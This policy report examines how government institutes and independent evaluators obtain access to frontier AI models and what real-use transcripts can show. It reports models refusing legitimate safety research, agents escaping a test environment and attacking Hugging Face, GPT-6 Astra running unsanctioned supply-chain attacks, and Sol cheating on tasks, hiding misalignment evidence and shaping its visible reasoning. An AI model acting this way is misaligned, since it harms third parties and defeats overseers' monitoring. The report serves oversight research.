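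An outsider can learn something about a chat model before its release from public conversations alone. When graders couldn't read the model's reasoning, their estimates of misaligned behaviour were off by an average factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. However, WildChat is of little use for evaluating coding agents, and nobody knows whether it predicts the behaviour of other companies' models as well as it does that of OpenAI's.

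Evaluators can also use records from an organisation's own staff, as UK AISI did. Other institutes, companies and universities that use these models could do the same without asking the developer for anyone's data. Such records would be more recent than WildChat, but narrower. All of UK AISI's real sessions used one model, Sonnet 4.5, and came from people who work on AI security, whose requests are probably unusual.

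None of this shows outsiders how the developer itself uses its models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists agent logs among the internal records that evaluators could examine if they worked inside a developer. Some evaluators did so after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Access parity would also support sharing some of this material, since Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on real sessions in their own evaluations.

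### What a random sample can establish

Evaluators can also use records of real use to check whether behaviour they saw in a test happens outside it. In UK AISI's scenarios, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with legitimate safety research. Souly and colleagues then saw similar refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format text describing the test scenarios. It also refused to help edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use, until a researcher added a file explaining why the research mattered. Opus 4.5 refused the second task even with the explanation.

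Two anecdotes show that the refusals weren't merely a product of the tests, but they can't show how common refusals are. For that, an evaluator needs a random sample. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of all transcripts, the chance of seeing no case of it in n randomly chosen transcripts is

P(no cases) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with having found nothing:

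p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

An evaluator who reads 3,000 random transcripts and finds no bad case can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 transcripts, the evaluator needs to read about 300,000.

These figures assume that the evaluator recognises every bad case. If a grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles:

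| Random transcripts with no bad case found | Highest likely rate if the grader catches every case | Highest likely rate if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.002% |

A rate below 0.1% may not be reassuring for a popular service. If users held ten million conversations a day, up to 10,000 of them could still be bad. Whether that is acceptable depends on the behaviour, since a false claim to have searched the web is much less serious than help with a weapon.

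The sample also has to be random. If a developer chooses the transcripts, or supplies only those from one customer, the calculation doesn't apply to the rest. Many transcripts from the same user or the same long-running agent provide less evidence than the same number from unrelated sources, because the behaviour in them is likely to be similar.

Discovering an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour takes more data than spotting one case of a known kind, because a single odd reply is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would detect a new kind once it had appeared ten times. With about 700,000 samples, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they calculated that they could rule out only those occurring in more than about 0.003% of replies, or one in 35,000. By the simpler formula, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a behaviour that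 occurs about once in 230,000 replies.

This method is unlikely to catch very rare disasters. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that evaluators could deliberately sample more of the conversations where trouble is likely and then correct for the imbalance. Each transcript would then be more informative, but evaluators would need some idea of where the trouble will be.

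### What the records leave out

Even a very large sample covers only the conversations the evaluator is allowed to use, and privacy rules out many others. For its study, OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It removed identifying information and published only aggregate results. Its main analyses excluded temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI's own staff, Codex and software that connects directly to the models. They also excluded conversations with attached files, though for technical reasons.

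These exclusions are reasonable, but the rates therefore don't cover everything the models do. They largely omit agents working for businesses, and people seeking help with something harmful may well prefer temporary chats. Privacy is an even greater obstacle for outside evaluators. A user who lets OpenAI improve its models with a conversation hasn't obviously agreed to let another organisation read it, and a conversation can reveal who someone is even without a name. Evaluators may be able to query the records without receiving copies, but this too depends on the developer's cooperation.

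Some records are missing by accident. The Next Web reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for contractors and also stopped the system from recording the traffic it flagged. Someone who checked only the records of flagged traffic would have found nothing to review. When Anthropic went back to the raw transcripts, Claude Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 as high risk, including 757 from the company's own teams.

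A search can also miss part of the records. After Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. It used AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found the omission while assembling transcripts to share with METR. These were test records, but a search of customer records can miss some in the same way. No calculation based only on the searched transcripts would reveal the gap.

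Graders also add uncertainty, because they are often least reliable on the behaviours that matter most. A grader may pass a deceptive reply, for example, without evidence of what the model intended. OpenAI's graders use the model's reasoning to identify misaligned behaviour, so they would miss more if that reasoning became less informative. An evaluator could estimate how much a grader misses by mixing known bad transcripts into the sample, though the estimate would apply only to similar cases.

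Data from real use solves the problem of models recognising a test, but a model in real use may still suspect that someone is watching and behave differently. According to Business Standard, Anthropic thinks that models may know more about how it monitors them than researchers believe. A model could then behave well in the records that reviewers are likely to read and badly elsewhere.

Searching the records also finds a behaviour only after it has happened, which is too late for the first people harmed. Simulated deployment can sometimes find it earlier. Williams and colleagues showed in hindsight that their method would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method finds rarer problems.

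Old conversations also can't include situations that haven't arisen yet. People will ask a more capable model for different things and connect it to new tools, and it may misbehave in ways that no past request would have prompted. When an audit finds alarming behaviour, Anthropic asks whether a similar situation could plausibly occur in real use. Past records can show that one has occurred, but they can't rule out one in the future. UK AISI had to invent its sabotage scenarios because its staff's ordinary coding sessions couldn't show what a model would do if a company put it in charge of retraining its own successor.

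## What access have government institutes obtained?

UK AISI and CAISI test closed AI models under voluntary agreements with developers, while the European Commission has some legal powers to demand access. The institutes' access varies between companies and even between tests, and much of the public information about it comes from the developers.

### The agreements and their terms

The American agreements date back to August 2024, when CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST, the federal standards agency that houses the institute, announced that the institute would suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had also renegotiated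 the two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives some of the agreements' terms. CAISI can test models before and after release and do research with the companies. Staff from across government may take part, and CAISI can run tests in classified environments. Developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. The announcement doesn't mention reasoning traces or activations, a minimum time for testing, or a right to retest a model after the developer changes it. The agreements may cover these points, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

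UK AISI announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026, it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to share access to models with each other. By the end of that year, they had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The most important American terms may be in a document the White House has kept private. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a 30-day review window before the release of frontier models, according to The Next Web. Officials finished a voluntary framework for these reviews in August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework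 for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Some of the White House AI framework's contents have leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which matters less for access because anyone can download an open model and examine its activations. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the framework is also supposed to set requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These requirements mainly protect the developer's secrets during a test. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all commented on a draft. It isn't public whether the framework also entitles testers to reasoning traces or activations.

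### UK AISI's access, test by test

UK AISI had unequal access to the four models in its alignment study, which found no confirmed sabotage by any of them. Anthropic gave Souly and colleagues the full reasoning traces of its three models, but they did not have GPT-5's full traces. One of the Anthropic models was a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers had used an even earlier checkpoint to help design their scenarios.

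The study's conclusion is better supported for the Claude models than for GPT-5, because the researchers had to judge GPT-5 mainly from its behavior.

OpenAI had been much more open with UK AISI on another project that year. From May 2025, the institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, from helping people misuse biology. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the institute received:

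- prototypes of the safeguards that OpenAI had not released
- helpful-only versions of the models
- OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse
- the chain of thought of OpenAI's safety monitors, which are models that check for misuse

OpenAI also switched off some protections so the testers could attack one part of the system at a time, and stopped the system from banning their accounts. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testing started again. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5's release in August.

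UK AISI could read the reasoning of the monitors that guarded GPT-5, but in its alignment study it couldn't read the full reasoning of GPT-5 itself. This suggests that access depends a lot on the project, not only on how much a developer trusts the institute. UK AISI has continued its work on monitors, and in July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies.

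The arrangement for GPT-5.5 worked less well. In spring 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting past the model's cybersecurity safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had addressed the problem and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But UK AISI could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

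UK AISI found the jailbreak in an earlier configuration, and OpenAI may have fixed it before release, so the finding doesn't show that the released model was unsafe. But the public evidence about the released configuration comes from OpenAI. Access to activations wouldn't have solved this problem, because UK AISI lacked a proper chance to attack that configuration.

A later incident exposed a different gap in the arrangements. UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 such actions the institute counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and the other two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI was running GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

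Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers had deliberately given the models internet access, and that it was unclear how each side expected such tests to run. An OpenAI spokesperson said the reduced safeguards did not reflect ordinary use. When a developer lets testers remove safeguards, the two sides evidently also need to agree on what the model can access.

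UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, entirely in simulation so that the model couldn't harm anyone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute again switched off the cyber classifiers, this time to see what the model would attempt without them. The prompt asked Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. In 29.2% of runs, it also completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests.

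UK AISI evidently had some access to Astra's reasoning. In many runs, Astra requested permission for an attack and received an automatic message that left the decision to its judgement. Sometimes it treated that message as consent, even after writing in its reasoning that the message was probably automated, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra also often recognised the task's limits in its reasoning and then went beyond them. These details make an innocent misunderstanding seem less likely than it would from the attacks alone. Help Net Security doesn't specify whether UK AISI read the raw reasoning or a summary.

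The institute considers simulation awareness the main limitation of these results, because Astra may have acted more boldly or with more restraint after noticing signs that its surroundings weren't real. The real incidents show that such attacks can happen outside a simulation, but not whether 29.2% is too high or too low.

Reading Astra's reasoning can only partly settle this. According to Financial Express, OpenAI tested whether its models could change what they write in their reasoning when told to. With traces of moderate length, Astra did so 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed it only 16.1% of the time. Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring its reasoning, and some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning at all. OpenAI concludes that it is important to develop auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of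 thought.

UK AISI has since tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the model completed the institute's hardest simulated network attack in all 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The researchers had mistakenly started the newer models further inside the network than intended. Test awareness matters little for a success of this kind, so the institute needed little more than a capable model and a good test.

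### What CAISI has obtained

CAISI's best-documented case is also about security. In 2025 it received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its staff understand how the system worked, and they attacked the product after its release. OpenAI reports that they found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into.

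At first, CAISI thought that OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. It then got past those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report.

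Early access helped CAISI prepare, but CAISI carried out its attacks on the released system. OpenAI's account doesn't mention access to the agent's reasoning traces or activations, which an attacker wouldn't have had. The case shows that CAISI's staff can find serious flaws, but not how they would investigate a model that behaves well because it recognises a test.

Neither OpenAI's account nor NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements mentions evaluation awareness. Both are short descriptions of CAISI's work, not technical reports, so the omission doesn't prove that CAISI ignores the subject. O'Brien argues that CAISI lacks the time and access it needs to test frontier models rigorously. He wants it to work with developers on standards for secure access to activations, information about training data and the results of internal tests. He also thinks Congress should consider requiring such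 access.

CAISI has since become harder to assess from outside. Garance Burke reports in *Associated Press' Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety (2026)* that it has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Two former officials told Burke that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

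### Activations, steering and deployment data

The published accounts of these tests describe no case in which a developer gave either institute a closed model's activations, the ability to steer it, or records of its use by customers:

| Test | What the developer provided | What was missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, alignment study (2025) | Full reasoning traces for three Claude models, and a pre-release version of one | GPT-5's full reasoning traces |
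| UK AISI, biological safeguards (2025) | Prototypes, helpful-only models, internal policy and the monitors' reasoning | No mention of activations |
| UK AISI, GPT-5.5 safeguards (2026) | A version to attack before launch | A proper test of the final configuration |
| UK AISI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Pre-release model without cyber classifiers, and some form of its reasoning | Whether the reasoning was raw |
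| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent (2025) | Early access, then the released product | No mention of reasoning traces or activations |

There is no publicly known government test in which access to a closed model's internals resolved a doubt about evaluation awareness. The institutes may still have had such access, since most of the terms are private and either side may have reasons not to publish them.

UK AISI published a post on its research into white-box control in July 2025 and used probes in its auditing game on sandbagging, so lack of interest doesn't explain its gap in access. The institute made its realistic coding tests from its own staff's sessions, which gave it some data from real use without Anthropic having to grant access. It had no comparable substitute for a closed model's activations.

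The Astra test is the clearest case where more access could have helped. UK AISI could have looked in Astra's activations for signs that it recognised the simulation without saying so. It could also have used steering to weaken that recognition, then counted the attacks again. Neither method is reliable enough to give a certain answer, but both address the limitation that the institute considered most important. According to Financial Express, OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to relying on visible reasoning. If OpenAI comes to rely on this monitoring in its own safety assessments, the principle of access parity would entitle UK AISI to equivalent access.

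### What each side brings to the negotiation

The institutes can draw on government expertise that a developer can't easily buy. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, which includes experts from agencies such as the Department of Energy, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. People with security clearance can test a model against secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that the company's staff may not be allowed to see. Under the White House framework, the benchmarks for cyber capabilities are also classified.

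Government institutes also lend developers credibility. OpenAI acknowledges that outside analysis of its security "builds accountability and trust". A favourable result from a government institute helps a developer more than one from its own staff, provided that people believe the institute could have published an unfavourable one. CAISI may lend less credibility if it no longer publishes its findings or appears to answer to the White House.

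Developers may also have a political interest in cooperating with government testers. OpenAI wants the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI, as part of a single national safety regime. A respected federal tester would make that proposal more convincing.

Developers control nearly everything the institutes need for a test. They decide when an early version of a model is ready, which safeguards to remove, whether to share the model's reasoning, and when to release it. An institute that objects can decline to test or publish its complaints, but it then risks learning less about the next model. This imbalance is greatest shortly before a release, when a government most wants to know what the model can do and the company has the least time to spare.

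Classified expertise also doesn't help much with evaluation awareness. An expert on pathogens can judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, but can't tell from the answer alone whether the model was sandbagging. This expertise is the institutes' strongest bargaining asset, so they get good access for tests of dangerous capabilities and misuse, where developers need their help. Developers have less reason to give them access to a model's internals for alignment tests.

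### Does voluntary access leave too much to the developer?

In Transformer, Shakeel Hashim uses the GPT-5.5 case to argue that testing is of limited use if the institutes can't verify that a model is safe to release and the company has no obligation to listen to them. He acknowledges that OpenAI's updated safeguards may work and that it has other protections, such as banning suspicious accounts, but he objects to the company making the decision.

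OpenAI's best reply is that voluntary collaboration has improved its safeguards. In 2025, UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes and others to further training of OpenAI's classifiers. The institute also found ways to get malicious content into or out of the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI then blocked them. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. OpenAI says UK AISI agrees that the safeguards became substantially stronger.

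This is good evidence that cooperation can work, even though it comes from an interested party. OpenAI built custom configurations for the testers and changed them in response to the testers' findings. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but that kind of help would be harder to require.

But these fixes all concern flaws that OpenAI wanted to find. Nobody at the company benefits from a flaw that lets attackers impersonate its customers, and engineers could fix that one in a day. An alignment test could produce a much less welcome result, such as evidence that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. That may have no quick fix, and the sensible response could be to delay the release. The successful collaborations don't show how a developer would respond to such a result, or whether it would grant the access needed to obtain one. The GPT-5.5 case is closer to that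 situation, and OpenAI launched the product before UK AISI could verify the safeguards.

Stronger institutes wouldn't remove this problem as long as access remained voluntary, but they could make refusal more embarrassing. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September "no substitute for hard law", according to the Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

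The accord may also make the government's role less clear. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies are also encouraged to set up their own evaluation systems or hire outsiders. A company may well give an auditor it hires deeper access than CAISI gets, but it can also decide not to rehire that auditor.

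## What access have independent evaluators negotiated?

Independent evaluators can't offer developers classified knowledge or a government's endorsement, but in 2026 some began working inside developers' offices, with access to staff, documents and internal systems. Before that, independent evaluators ran nearly all their tests through an API, a connection that lets outside software send text to a model and receive its replies.

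### Testing through an API

Evaluators can get more access through an API than ordinary customers do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists what the company provided for tests of GPT-5, including early checkpoints and some of its own results. Evaluators in biology and cybersecurity tested versions with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's reasoning traces. By default, OpenAI offered only models meant for the public or ready for release, and it decided when a test needed more access.

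OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Evaluators must submit any publication for OpenAI's written approval, and everything an unreleased model writes counts as confidential. An evaluator who caught an unreleased model faking good behaviour would therefore need OpenAI's permission to publish the evidence. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit its review to those grounds. OpenAI offers to pay evaluators, though some decline, and it says payment never depends on the results.

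Access to checkpoints lets evaluators compare models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment that compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming. This comparison is sound if the models recognise tests about equally often, but counting how often they mention being tested can't establish that.

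Most tests through an API fell well short of AEF-1's 20 business days. Work inside the developers has generally lasted longer:

| Evaluation | Setting | Time |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 | Pre-release test | Three working days |
| SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra | Pre-release test | Four business days |
| UK AISI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release test | About a week |
| METR, Anthropic's internal systems | Inside the company | One person for three weeks |
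| METR and Redwood Research, Hugging Face incident | Inside OpenAI | Three people for six days |
| METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI's internal systems | Inside the company | Two people for three weeks |
| Apollo Research, OpenAI's models and safeguards | Inside the company | Six people for four months |

If all six members of Apollo's team work full-time, they will have about 500 working days between them. METR's researcher at Anthropic had 15.

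### METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and published an unusually detailed account of its terms. OpenAI provided:

- the final checkpoint and a railfree version
- the model's raw reasoning traces
- a guide to setting up Codex
- updated answers to METR's questions about key safety claims
- information about incidents inside OpenAI in which the model had misbehaved

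METR mainly wanted to know what Sol could do, but it struggled to get a reliable answer. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, based on how long they take humans. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust, and relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol wasn't far ahead of existing models.

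METR found the model's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had noticed and shared the incidents, and had avoided training against the chain of thought, so METR reasoned that it would probably also notice more serious problems, such as systematic attempts to gain power. The reassurance is modest, because a model that hid only its serious misbehaviour would produce the same record.

METR's worry about later models is more persuasive. If a future model misbehaves much less, its training may have worked, or it may have learned to evade detection. Sol had shown substantial awareness of its situation, had reasoned about the evaluation environment, and in some incidents had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR concluded that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't determine which explanation is right, because this "requires deep access to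 internal systems". Even with raw traces from the final model, an evaluator may not learn what changed during training, or whether the developer used its monitors' findings to change the model.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and says it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Under terms like these, giving an evaluator more confidential evidence also lets the developer block more of the evaluator's conclusions.

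### The first assessments inside developers

METR had begun getting deeper access a few months earlier. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' raw reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public report. The companies had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which relays METR's posts.

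In March 2026, METR went further and placed a staff member at Anthropic for three weeks to test some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The assessment was a one-off, and METR and Anthropic only tentatively planned a follow-up.

METR's next embedded assessment followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra are METR staff, and Greenblatt, of Redwood, worked under contract to METR.

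The terms of the investigation were narrow. OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed on seven questions in advance, that the investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. In late November, Goyal, Cen and Ho still described this as the only outside investigation of the breach.

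The records were also incomplete. According to Reuters, the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but gaps in the data led to two more visits, and they received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit. Charnock and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of the agents' activity was still missing, because software environments had reset or runs had ended early.

The three researchers also had only six days, far too little time to read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. Even if they had split the message board between them and read nothing else for eight hours a day, each would have needed to read more than two entries a second. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in model use. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt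 later wrote that the agents' work was often missing key details, wrong or overconfident.

METR had asked for better access than this. In a proposal from 28 July, it argued that outside investigators should be able to run every model involved in an incident and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. The investigators would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data for similar episodes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A more thorough investigation could include training a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour changes.

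Being able to run the model is particularly important for questions about test detection. Wijk and colleagues identified wanting to understand how the scorer worked as one of the agents' main motives. Investigators who could run the model could have removed the signs of a scorer, left everything else the same, and checked whether the agents still attacked, which transcripts alone couldn't show.

METR and Redwood also tried a more planned arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and METR and Redwood had no independent right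 to disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

### September's promises and the dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an external review team with "ongoing access". Its members would have desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues add that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no commitment.

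Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic said it was still working out what Faculty could examine and how Faculty would report its findings, so the announcement did not show how independent the work would be.

The AI Evaluator Forum, the body behind the AEF-1 standard, endorsed embedded assessments and set out minimum terms for making them credible. According to Reuters, evaluators asked in a public letter for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

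The main dispute soon became who would control the findings. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposed safeguard would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

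Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. If Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, counts as new, it will need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It told Reuters that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Two weeks later, METR and Redwood revealed that they didn't have the right to disclose this in the summer trial, but said they expected more transparency in future.

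A company can also influence a report without cutting anything. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They acknowledged that their concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents also influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. A contract that gave them full editorial control wouldn't have removed that concern, because they would still have needed developers to invite them in again.

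### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that develops ways to examine AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in reading models' internals. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with staff. OpenAI also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord.

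The terms differ considerably. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes most of the details below:

| Assessor | Question | Access | Duration | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and approved staff | Four months | Two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
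| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did existing tests miss? | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | No period given in OpenAI's description | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they cover? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and approved researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
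| Goodfire | What can models' internals reveal about problems during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | No period given in OpenAI's description | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. These terms are much better than those of the summer trial, although OpenAI can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion.

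OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement with METR for a broader assessment of its monitors, but they still have to settle the scope.

### Which assessments address test detection?

OpenAI's descriptions don't name test detection as a question in its own right, though the subject is hard to avoid in Apollo's assessment. Apollo will examine four claims:

1. OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
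2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not lead models to do so.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Test detection could undermine the claim about strong tests. The claim about internal use is less affected because it draws on real work. Both depend on whether subversion leaves detectable reasoning, because Apollo can't count attempts that leave no trace. Apollo will report on training incentives separately and cover the other three claims together. This is sensible, because if the evidence that reasoning is detectable is weak, readers should also be less confident that the tests and records of use would have revealed any subversion.

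Transluce is reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. A review of quality should consider whether models recognise the tests, but the published description doesn't promise that this one will. METR's work depends less on tests because it can examine what models did during training. A model may recognise training episodes too, but evaluators still learn how it behaved when its actions earned rewards. Goodfire has the most suitable methods for finding awareness that a model doesn't mention, but its stated task is to help OpenAI debug and align models. Any outside evidence about such awareness would therefore depend on what Goodfire chooses to look for and publish.

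### How independent is this access?

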